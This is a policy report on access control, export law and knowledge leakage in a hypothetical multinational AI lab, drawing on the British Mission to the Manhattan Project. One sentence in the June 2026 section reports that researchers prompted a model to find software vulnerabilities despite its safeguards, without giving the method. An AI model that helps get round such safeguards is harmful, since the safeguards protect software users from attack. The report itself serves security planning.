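Sessions matter because people often hold a powerful role they rarely need. An engineer who is also a stand-in administrator can work all week with only the engineering role switched on. An intruder who takes over that session gets only an engineer's permissions.

Roles can also form a hierarchy in which each role inherits the permissions of those below it. The head of pretraining could then do whatever a pretraining engineer can, with no separate list to maintain. But people near the top would inherit a great deal. In a lab with one director of research, the director's country would have a national who could open almost everything. The lab can avoid this by putting its most sensitive permissions in roles outside the hierarchy, so that nobody inherits them by promotion.

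The last element is a set of constraints, the best known of which is separation of duties. The 2004 American standard, which NIST researchers drafted with Sandhu, describes a static and a dynamic form. Static separation prevents anyone from holding two conflicting roles. The example lab could use it to keep people who train the model from also holding the secret tests. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session, which would stop someone from requesting a copy of the weights and approving the request in one sitting.

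A multinational lab could also require two people from different member countries to approve any copy of the weights. This rule uses nationality without ranking the members. If a government ordered its nationals to copy the weights, they would need someone from another member country to approve the copy.

The power to assign people to roles matters more than most of the permissions those roles carry. Sandhu (1998) describes a further set of models for administering roles, including one for assigning users. Under that model, an administrator can appoint people only to a stated range of roles, and only if they already meet a stated condition. In the example lab, the head of pretraining might appoint any vetted employee as a pretraining engineer but have no power to admit anyone to the compartment that holds the data mixture. If one member's nationals held all the administrative roles, the other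 members would have good reason to distrust the whole system, even if the roles themselves looked fair.

### One engineer from member C

In the example lab, member C has 20 people on the pretraining team. Each has the role "pretraining engineer", as do their colleagues from A, B, D and E.

| Item | What the role allows |
|---|---|
| Training code | Read and change, after a colleague's review |
| Settings and logs of pretraining runs, failed ones included | Read |
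| Checkpoints | Load on the lab's machines, but not copy elsewhere |
| Evaluation scores | Read |
| Exact data mixture | Start runs that use it, but not open the file |
| Training text | See small samples |
| Post-training tasks and graders | No access |
| Secret tests for the final evaluation | No access |

The mixture is in a compartment open to five named people. She can still train with it because her training job refers to the mixture by a version number, and an automatic account with its own permission fetches the proportions. This protects the file, but when a run starts to go badly, she can't check whether the cause is a change in the data or a fault in her code, and has to ask one of the five. Olmo 3's developers adjusted their mixture through repeated small trials, so such questions would come up often.

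Her role also opens the record of failed runs, because she could not do the job without it.

If she transfers to post-training, an administrator removes her old role and adds the new one, preferably in a single step, since a removal left for later may never happen. If she has to help her successor for a month, she can keep the old role with an expiry date. She will still remember what she learned, however, and after two or three transfers she will understand more of the pipeline than any single role would let her see. The lab could limit this by barring anyone who has worked on training from the secret tests for a year, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes mixed teams useful.

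A secondment home needs more care, because if C's ministry borrows her for six months, she remains a lab employee but takes daily instructions from a government. The lab should suspend her role rather than leave it active but unused, because anyone who can reach her desk at the ministry could use a working account to get into the lab's systems. She could still receive whatever the lab sends to all member governments. When she returns, she should get the permissions for the job she comes back to, which may not be her old one.

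Access is hardest to set when a country gives notice that it will withdraw. Suppose C's government announces that it will leave in twelve months. If the lab locks out all 100 of C's nationals that day, every team loses a fifth of its people, and the lab punishes staff for a decision they did not make. If the lab changes nothing, those staff have a year to collect material. As a compromise, the lab could let them finish their current work but give them no access to new compartments, block large transfers, and offer a direct contract to anyone who wants to stay.

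Any of these responses requires the lab to know which member country each person came from. Role-based access does not need this information, and its basic model does not include it, so the lab has to keep it in a separate record with its own rules about who may consult it and when.

### What security guidance adds

Most published security advice for AI developers concerns the weights. The standard early reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. They advise developers to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. They also recommend a programme against insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access.

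RAND's report defines five security levels by the attacker a developer can probably stop, from amateurs at the first to the most determined operations of leading states at the fifth. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but no company met it in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A mixed lab needs more than the third level because an insider there might be acting on a state's instructions with help from its intelligence service, which would combine two threats that RAND places at different levels.

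When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At a hypothetical but plausible limit of one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Copying a 20-kilobyte file with the data mixture takes a fiftieth of a second. Speed limits therefore don't protect the secrets that a mixed team shares most widely.

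In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and from insiders compromised by a state. A company can reasonably decide that it isn't yet ready to defend against its own most trusted engineers. A lab of five governments would find it much harder to exclude that threat, since its access rules exist because its members suspect one another.

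Compartments protect methods better than file permissions do, because they can also cover conversation. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used a practice called "tenting" while it developed the reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry. Before discussing the project in a shared office, staff had to check that the other person was in the Strawberry tent too. Such a rule depends on people asking and accepting the answer. OpenAI defined this tent by project. A multinational lab would have to make sure that its tents did not end up separating staff by nationality, because colleagues would probably resent that far more than a division by project.

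Belfield, who favours a US-led partnership with allied countries, warns that government-grade security would hurt recruitment and slow research. Both effects are plausible, although nobody has measured them in a frontier lab. A researcher with offers from several companies may not want to wait for a clearance or work without an ordinary internet connection. Slower experiments would also make it harder for the lab to keep up with developers who work under lighter rules, which is its reason for existing. These are reasons to keep the mixture, the weights and the secret tests in a few small compartments and to leave ordinary training work open to the whole team.

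### Deemed exports

Even if a lab defines its roles without regard to nationality, the law may still require it to consider nationality when granting access. The clearest example is the American rule on deemed exports. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows controlled code to a Polish colleague has legally exported it to Poland.

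According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents, or protected persons such as refugees. For everyone else, BIS generally goes by the most recent citizenship, so it would treat an Indian who becomes British as British even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. A lab's record of nationalities therefore goes out of date when someone naturalises, even if their job stays the same.

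A similar rule applies to American technology overseas. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing it in one foreign country to a national of another is a deemed re-export, with some exceptions. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that receives controlled American technology and whose worker from country B needs it for his duties but is not a permanent employee. The firm must first obtain any licence it would need to send the technology to country B. Staff on loan from member governments or national companies are often in this position. A mixed lab outside the United States that uses controlled American technology may therefore be safer hiring people permanently than borrowing them.

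A deemed export needs a licence only if some control applies to that technology and that destination, and much research is exempt from the rule. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* exempts fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and research that uses public information. The rule would have posed little risk to BigScience, and it may pose little to the European Future AI Initiative if the initiative publishes as much as "open" suggests. A lab that keeps its methods secret can't rely on these exemptions for them.

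For a time, US regulations listed the weights of advanced models as a controlled item. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced licences for exporting them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 without ever having enforced it, according to the agency's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same measure deleted the classification for model weights. By December 2026 the control list therefore had no standing entry for weights, but the events of June had already shown that the lack of an entry gives little protection.

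### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the suspension applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees.

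Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US export controls, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

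The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He reserved the right to change both the licence requirements and the list. Fable stayed under control until 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

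The legal basis was weak in places. The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay also argues that answering a foreigner's prompt probably doesn't export anything, because users never see the weights or source code, and BIS has long held that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The government's best argument is that users could copy the model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined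 engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Those doubts apply more to customers than to staff. The Harvard Law Review essay treats employees who work directly with weights as a separate case, and concludes that access to weights probably is a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the company's foreign engineers, the kind of people who would make up a mixed lab.

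BIS's older position on remote access may help some of them. For years it held that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server, provided they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that the November rule narrows this position without overturning it. The new restriction concerns data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Legal exposure therefore depends on role, as access does. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model is in a fairly good position, and a much better one than the engineer from C, who reads the training code and loads checkpoints.

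Suppose that in the example lab A is the United States, the mixed teams work there, and nobody from the other members has permanent residence. An order in June's terms would bar 400 of the 500 staff from the model it named, leaving each stage with 20 of its 100 people. Under one stage per country, A's own 100 staff could keep working but could not hand the controlled technology to anyone else. The June order named two finished models, so the government would need another letter to cover the next one in training. It could send one quickly. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies did not review the June action and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

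The coalitions in the main proposals exclude the United States, which lowers this risk but does not remove it, because American rules still apply to American technology used abroad. A member state could also pass a similar law. The founding agreement could ask members to promise in advance to license one another's nationals in the lab as a class, much as the June 26 letter eventually did for Anthropic's staff. It should also make someone responsible for keeping an accurate list of nationalities. Anthropic had to lock everyone out because it could not tell who was foreign, and a lab that refuses on principle to record nationality would have the same problem with its own employees.

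The rule affects ordinary hiring even without a special order. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, the immigration lawyer Kripa Upadhyay (2026) warns that routine workplace access to controlled technology can require a licence for foreign staff, including in AI companies. Upadhyay therefore argues that employers can no longer treat export compliance and immigration separately. A mixed lab would have to handle them together for most of its staff.

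### How access by role goes wrong

The most common fault is that people keep permissions from their old jobs. When someone changes jobs, administrators add the new role on the first day because the person can't work without it, but they may forget to remove the old one. Suppose a fifth of the example lab's staff change jobs each year and administrators forget the old role in one case out of ten. After five years there have been 500 moves and about 50 leftover roles. These are easy to find because the logs show which permissions go unused. Removing any permission unused for 90 days will annoy a few people but eliminate most leftover roles.

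A role can also favor one country's nationals without naming a nationality. It might require a security clearance that only A's government grants, or experience on a machine that only A owns. Sometimes such a requirement is justified, since a team that filters Polish text needs people who read Polish. To find requirements that aren't justified, the lab can compare the holders of a role with the pool they came from. If it picked five people at random from a stage with 20 nationals of each member, all five would come from one country about once in a thousand draws. A mixture compartment whose five members all come from one country therefore needs an explanation. Saying that they happened to be the best candidates is a poor explanation unless someone can show how the lab compared them with the others.

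Informal talk is harder to detect. In the mixed version of the example lab, each of the five members has 20 people in every team, so each person has 80 compatriots in the other four teams. That makes 20,000 pairs of people across the lab who share a country but not a team. With one stage per country there are no such pairs, because compatriots all work on the same stage, as C's people do on pretraining. Most of the pairs will never meet, and most who do will talk about things other than their work. But compatriots share a language and often a social life, and a government could learn about the whole pipeline by interviewing one national from each team when they came home on leave.

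File logs don't show when people share restricted information in conversation, such as over lunch. The lab may only see indirect signs, such as a post-training engineer who avoids a setting that the pretraining team rejected last week and can't explain why. This is weak evidence, since good engineers often have the same idea independently. The lab could put compartments in separate rooms, as OpenAI's tents did in a looser way, but doing so everywhere would give up the quick exchange between teams that is the main reason for mixing them.

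The newest problem comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, such as editing code or analysing a failed run. An agent needs permissions too, and it is convenient to give it one account that can read everything. The engineer from C can't open the data mixture, but she can ask the agent why yesterday's run went badly. If the agent can open the mixture, it may tell her that the share of code was too high and give the figure. She would then have learned a secret without stealing it, and may not realise that it was one.

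The remedy is to run the agent in the session of the person instructing it, so that it can open a file only if both she and it have permission. The same limit has to apply to any other agent it calls. This makes agents less useful, because some faults can be found only by someone who can see both the data and the code, and engineers will press for exceptions. Regularly checking the logs for agent accounts that open files closed to the people instructing them would catch many of those exceptions. The check would miss an agent trained on the lab's internal documents, because that knowledge is in its weights, where file permissions don't apply. Such an agent belongs in the same compartment as the most secret document in its training data.

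Agents also make the legal problem worse. Greenberg Traurig advises companies that an internal tool or autonomous agent can cause a deemed export by passing a request to a controlled model if the request came, even indirectly, from a foreign employee. To comply with an order like June's, a lab would have to trace each request through every agent back to the person who started it, and know that person's nationality.

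## Estimating what a departing member takes with it

When a member country leaves, the lab can close its nationals' accounts the same day, but it can't take back what they remember. An estimate of leakage therefore has to start with which secrets people can remember and how many people know each one.

### Files and memory

Researchers who study how technology spreads separate explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, such as an engineer's feeling that a training run is about to go wrong.

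People remember plenty of explicit things too, so closing their accounts removes only part of that knowledge.

| Item | What the lab can withhold | What staff still know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file | The model's size and design |
| Data mixture | The exact proportions and filters | Rough proportions, and which sources helped most |
| Training code | The code | How it is organised, and which parts kept failing |
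| Failed experiments | Logs and scores | Which ideas failed, and often why |
| Running a large training job | Almost nothing | The skill itself |

The model weights cost the most to make, but they are the easiest asset to keep from a departing member. The training data mixture is much harder to protect, because an engineer who remembers roughly how much of it was code and mathematics can work out the rest with small trial models.

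All this assumes that the files are on the lab's machines. With mixed teams they normally would be, although a data centre on the departing member's territory would be a risk unless the lab had divided custody of the weights among several members. Under one stage per country, the country that owns a stage also owns its files and probably the machines. If the country that trains the base models leaves, it keeps every base model it has trained, along with the code and the logs, and the other members cannot cut off its access by closing accounts.

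### The calculation

The example lab allows a rough estimate of the knowledge that a departing member's nationals take with them. Suppose that each stage has the same number of equally valuable secrets, that every member is equally likely to leave, and that a secret leaks if any of the departing member's nationals knows it.

If each country works on one stage, a departing member knows all the secrets of its own stage and none from the other stages, so it takes 20% of the total.

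Under mixed teams, the leaver supplies 20 of each team's 100 people. Let *m* be the number of people on the team who know a given secret, and suppose that the lab chose them without regard to nationality. The secret stays safe only if all *m* of them come from the other 80. Write C(*n*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* people from *n* (this C has nothing to do with member C). The probability that the secret leaks is then

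*p*(*m*) = 1 − C(80, *m*) / C(100, *m*).

If two people hold a secret, the probability that the first comes from a remaining member is 80/100, and the probability that the second does too is then 79/99. The product is 0.64, so the secret leaks in 36% of departures. The figure rises to 68% with five holders and about 99% with 20. The 68% applies to the data mixture, which five named people can open. The record of failed runs would leak in every departure, because every pretraining engineer can read it.

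If only one person knows a secret, a departing member has a 20% chance of taking that person under either arrangement. The two arrangements tie only in this case, because a single holder cannot be spread across countries. Under both, a departing member takes a fifth of a secret's holders on average. If five people know a secret under one stage per country, all five belong to the same member, so one departure in five takes all of them and the rest take none. In mixed teams, most departures take at least one of the five. One informed person is enough to leak a fact, so spreading the holders across countries makes a leak more likely.

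The lab could lower the figure by drawing all five people who know the mixture from two countries. The mixture would then leak only when one of those two leaves, which is 40% of departures. If each member country instead gets one of the five places, which looks like the fairest rule, every departure leaks the mixture.

### How well the assumptions hold

Some secrets are worth far more than others. Suppose that pretraining and post-training each hold 35% of the total value and the other three stages 10% each. Under one stage per country, the average loss is still 20%, but C or D would take 35% and any other member 10%, and the lab can't choose who leaves. A mixed lab can respond by keeping its best secrets in smaller groups. If half the value is in secrets that two people know and half in secrets that 20 know, a departing member takes about 68% of the value. Smaller groups have a limited effect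 here because half the value is still widely known.

The owner of a stage also learns about the other stages through its handovers. If it can work out a share *f* of each of the other four stages' secrets, its departure leaks (1 + 4*f*)/5 of the total. This is 28% if *f* is a tenth and 40% if it is a quarter. For secrets that two people would know in a mixed lab, the two arrangements leak the same share when *f* is about 20%. For secrets with five holders, *f* would have to reach 60%. D would almost certainly learn at least a tenth of C's secrets by working on C's base models for years, but learning 60% of every other stage's secrets looks unlikely. One stage per country therefore probably keeps its advantage for widely known secrets and may lose it for closely held ones.

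A departing member that knows 68% of the secrets may still be unable to rebuild the pipeline, because it may lack an essential one. Suppose each of the five stages has one essential secret, known to five people. A member leaving a mixed lab has all five secrets with probability 0.68^5, or about 15%. If each stage has two such secrets, the chance falls to about 2%. Under one stage per country, the chance is zero unless the departing member has learned the other stages' secrets through handovers.

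A departing member can fill many gaps from published work such as the Olmo 3 recipe. If public sources cover 60% of what it needs, a country that owned one stage ends up with 68% (60% plus a fifth of the remaining 40%), and one leaving a mixed lab where five people know each secret ends up with about 87%. This shrinks the difference between the two arrangements from 48 percentage points to 19. Hiring narrows it further, since a country that owned pretraining needs only a few experienced people from each of the other stages, and commercial labs employ many such people.

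Some of the departing member's nationals may also prefer to stay. If half of them accept direct contracts with the lab, the chance that a secret with five holders leaks falls from 68% to 42%. The drop is less than half because one holder going home is enough to leak the secret.

### The British Mission

The closest historical case is the British Mission, a group of scientists Britain sent to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. They worked in mixed teams in a secret laboratory. The United States later ended the partnership and kept the files.

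Britain had been ahead at the start. In 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb was feasible, and a government committee agreed the following year. But Britain could not afford to build one during the war. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), an outline drawn from Margaret Gowing's official history, describes how the US Army took over the American project in 1942 and cut the exchange of information to very little.

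Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, wanted to keep the British out of the Manhattan Project. According to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), they suspected that Britain's real aim was scientific and commercial prestige after the war. Churchill persuaded Roosevelt otherwise, and the two leaders signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943.

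The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) set out who could learn what, and its rules resemble access by role. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange information on everything. Scientists could exchange information fully with people in the other country who worked on the same part of the research. For large production plants, the committee had to approve special arrangements case by case. The agreement also covered Britain's later use of its knowledge, letting the American president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially.

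The Manhattan Project's planners considered both arrangements open to a multinational AI lab. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, at first wanted the British at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, to work as a separate group, with their leader, James Chadwick, assigning tasks. The two sides soon dropped this idea and put the British into existing teams. Fakley counts 19 at Los Alamos, six of whom came to lead joint groups, and about 35 more at Berkeley. The British worked in most parts of Los Alamos, but not in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and they had no access to the plants that produced it.

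In return, Britain gave up almost all its work on the bomb at home when the scientists left, according to *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008). Until they returned, Britain therefore had no comparable team at home with which they could share what they learned.

### How the partnership ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their governments' full collaboration, military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum that promised "full and effective cooperation".

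They disagreed about what those words meant. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, summarises the telegrams that followed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that he had never understood it to include help with designing, building or running a plutonium plant.

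Congress then settled the matter by law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first offered the possibility of some scientific exchange with other countries, as Andrew Brown notes in an account of early nuclear policy. While Congress debated it, police arrested a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, for espionage. He had worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. The final version, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created a category of "restricted data" that covered both weapons and nuclear power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

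The law did make an exception for treaties the Senate had approved and for international agreements Congress later approved. The Quebec Agreement was neither, because two leaders had signed it in secret. Members of an AI lab would face the same risk if their exit terms rested on a leader's signature. They would be safer if each legislature had approved the terms, although a later legislature could still repeal them.

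Britain, the junior partner, did not choose to leave, unlike a member that withdraws voluntarily. This makes little difference to leakage, because its scientists still went home and the records still stayed with the senior partner.

### What the British could rebuild

The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and the team planned to copy the American design. Former members of the mission wrote "a working manual" from memory, hoping it would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos. MacKenzie tells the story in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (1996) that he wrote with Spinardi.

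The most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, who was also a Soviet spy. He remembered the work unusually well because he had been reporting on it to Moscow, and he had taken written material with him. Others also brought home some notes, legitimately or at least openly. *Fermi at Los Alamos* describes notes that Anthony French, a young member of the mission, took during a neutron physics course and reorganised in England in 1947.

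The manual saved its authors much less work than they had hoped. They could list the main parts of the design and explain the principle, but MacKenzie describes their practical knowledge as patchy. Although more than 20 people had been spread across the laboratory's divisions, they had not taken part in every aspect of its work. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, one of the subjects closed to them, was especially sketchy. They had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in America, and they had to invent or relearn many manufacturing methods. Even where they felt confident, they ran into practical difficulties, and they eventually changed the design they had meant to copy.

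The planners had badly underestimated the task. In November 1944 they expected a post-war research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Copying the bomb had taken longer than developing the original, partly because Britain had less money for producing the material and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled people.

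This mistake could matter for an AI lab too, because people on a large project know their own part well and may not notice how much they depend on colleagues. If C's government asks its returning engineers whether the country could train a frontier model alone, their sincere answer may be too optimistic. The same optimism would also make leaving look more attractive before the country decides.

Other countries' programmes offer a rough comparison. The dates below come from MacKenzie, who counts from the start of each development programme.

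| Programme | Dates | People from an earlier design team | Written information from an earlier team |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | None | Detailed description from Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | About 20 | Some notes, and a manual from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | None known | Fragments from Soviet advisers |

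We can't work out from the dates how many years the British Mission saved, because there are only five cases and their budgets were so different. The Soviet Union's four-year programme is weak evidence that files are worth more than people, because Stalin gave it enormous resources as well as the files. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work. France had neither the files nor the people and took as long as Britain, although it started eight years later, when more was public.

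Fakley, who worked at the British Ministry of Defence, thinks it helped a great deal and that the British programme would have gone very differently without it. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their separate work had produced very similar results. If that is right, the American law delayed Britain but did not keep it permanently behind in knowledge.

### Who had brought what

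Some of the expertise the British took home was already theirs when they arrived. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes letters in which Americans credited the mission with most of the laboratory's experience in one branch of theoretical physics. According to one letter, Los Alamos could not have found another competent senior theorist to lead Peierls's group without crippling other work.

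Other Americans were much less generous. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, quotes the official history of the Manhattan Project, which calls Britain's technical and engineering contribution "practically nil". She finds that the British have tended to overstate their part in joint efforts and the Americans to understate it. Both had a motive, since each country wanted credit and the argument also affected what Britain could claim afterwards.

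The example lab's calculation ignores this problem and counts a secret as leakage even if the departing member's own people discovered it before they joined. Members could reduce later disputes by recording on the first day what each one brings, but they would then have to describe their best methods to partners they may not yet trust.

### Breadth against depth

The British Mission had a few people in many parts of the laboratory, but little depth in any one of them. It plainly knew more than its headcount would suggest. Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff by the end of the war, and the 19 British scientists made up 0.6% of them. If the laboratory had chosen the holders of each secret at random, a secret known to 20 people would have reached the mission only 12% of the time. But six of the mission's members led groups, and group leaders hear about much more than their own experiments.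 A mixed AI lab should therefore look at which jobs a member's nationals hold as well as how many nationals it has.

The calculation also treats a secret as lost once a single person takes it home. This is reasonable for a fact, such as a setting that makes training unstable, but British experience suggests that it is wrong for a skill. One person who has watched colleagues run a difficult process may be unable to reproduce it. The figures change a great deal if the departing member needs three people who know a method to use it at home.

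| People on the team who know the method | Mixed teams, one person is enough | Mixed teams, three people needed | One stage per country, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 32% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 20% |

Suppose five people know a method, and it leaks only if three of them go home together. It then leaks almost four times as often with one stage per country as with mixed teams. With one stage per country, all five work for the same government, so when that government leaves, it takes a complete team that is used to working together. Mixed teams are better at containing skills that only a small group has, but worse at containing facts and widely shared skills.

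The British case is only indirect evidence on depth, because Britain never owned a stage. The French case is slightly closer, because some French scientists worked on producing nuclear material during the war but not on weapon design. France appears to have developed its own design later. We can't tell how much the wartime experience helped, since France started a decade later and domestic opposition had held the project back.

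The mission's experience does support closing a few subjects completely. The British could partly make up for scattered gaps by comparing what they remembered, but none of them could help with plutonium metallurgy because none had worked on it. In an AI lab, a member with no nationals in post-training would have the same kind of gap, though its engineers would have much more published work to read than the British had in 1947.

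### How AI may differ

AI methods age faster than the methods of the 1940s did. If a training secret loses half its value every year as other developers find it or something better, a departing member that needs five years to use it, as Britain did, would get about 3% of its original value. One that needs six months would get about 71%. The one-year half-life is a guess, but with any similar figure, the value a departing member gets depends heavily on how quickly it can use the secret.

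It also makes the notice period useful. If C gives twelve months' notice and the mixed lab immediately stops admitting C's nationals to new compartments, the closely held secrets they already know will have lost half their value by the time they leave. This doesn't work under one stage per country, because C has to keep running pretraining until its last day and so leaves with up-to-date knowledge.

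A leaver may also be able to reuse AI methods much sooner than Britain could reuse what it had learned. Britain had to repeat long and dangerous experiments, whereas an AI engineer who half-remembers a setting can test several values on small models within days. Software also behaves much the same on another cluster with the same chips, and a coding agent can rewrite a tool from a good description. Running very large jobs is probably the hardest skill to transfer, because faults that never appear on 1,000 chips may appear on 100,000, and a leaver without a large cluster can't practise it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge disappears if its holders stop work and train no successors. Engineers who go home to a country without enough chips could lose theirs in the same way.

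The more AI research is published, the less harm a departing member can do. An open release such as Olmo 3 reveals far more than the general account of the bomb project that the US government published in 1945. But the secrets that remain valuable are those at the frontier, and they are the main reason for a secret multinational lab to exist, so the amount of public research shouldn't reassure its members much.

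A leaver might pass the lab's secrets on to others, which would do more damage than using them at home. According to Gowing's *Independence Reconsidered* (1974), Britain realised that it would lose any chance of renewed collaboration with the United States if it seemed ready to share atomic information, even information it had produced itself. An AI lab could give former members a similar incentive by letting them rejoin or keep buying access to its models on condition that they protect what they know.

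Some researchers would count much of this leakage as a benefit. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want Europe to copy CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They attribute CERN's success partly to visiting scientists returning to their home institutions, which spreads knowledge to every member state. This argument suits an open research laboratory, which EFAI may become. It suits a lab with secret methods less well, but a government paying for such a lab partly to acquire skills may still insist that its engineers bring useful ones home.

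## Finding the stages that one member could stop

A member can cripple the lab by leaving, even if it takes no secrets home. If its staff were the only people who knew how to pretrain a model, the remaining members could not do it without them. This problem, called loss on exit, depends on what the remaining members can still do, so they can check for it before anyone leaves. They have reason to check even if they expect nobody to leave, because a government that could stop a stage can demand something for keeping it running.

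### The test

For each stage, the lab should ask who else could run it, how many months they would need to take over, and which files and people they would need. It should name a specific team rather than just a country, because a country with good university departments may still have nobody who can keep 100,000 chips busy.

If one member stops its stage, the stoppage lasts for the time the others need to take over the stage, minus the time they can carry on without it. If they can carry on for longer than the takeover takes, there is no stoppage. If C stops pretraining, D can go on improving the last base model for a while, so a quick takeover would prevent most of the harm. If B's engineers disappear during a large run, the next serious fault could end the run.

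The table applies this to the example lab with one stage per country. It assumes the departing member hands over its files but its people go home. The months are guesses, and the members of a real lab would have to debate them.

| Stage and owner | Who else could run it | What they would need | Months to take over | Months others can carry on | Stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (A) | Any member that already collects text | Datasets, filters, licences | 3 | 6 | None |
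| Training systems (B) | C and D, which use the code every day | Readable code, a few of B's engineers | 6 | 1 | 5 months |
| Pretraining (C) | D, in part | Base models, code, settings, logs, machines | 18 | 6 | 12 months |
| Post-training (D) | C, in part | Tasks, graders, code, machines | 9 | 3 | 6 months |
| Evaluation (E) | Any member, for the daily tests | Tests and scoring code | 3 | 1 | 2 months |

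The estimate of 18 months to rebuild pretraining seems plausible. Leicht guesses that a lavishly funded new lab could have a rudimentary model within months of getting its first clusters, and might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Rebuilding one stage should take less time than that, but not far less if the staff have left. It would take longer if C also owned the machines. The other members could rent replacements, but Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use one cluster, xAI's Colossus.

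Missing files can hold up a capable team for years. The American F-35 fighter programme needed a simulator for its final tests and gave the job to the US Navy because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had asked too high a price. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, published in May 2020, the simulator was by then three years late, partly because Lockheed had claimed the necessary aircraft and sensor data as its own intellectual property and did not hand them over until 2019. A lab that plans for D to take over pretraining should therefore keep C's code, settings and logs in joint custody from the start, which is much safer than relying on a promise to deliver them on the day C leaves.

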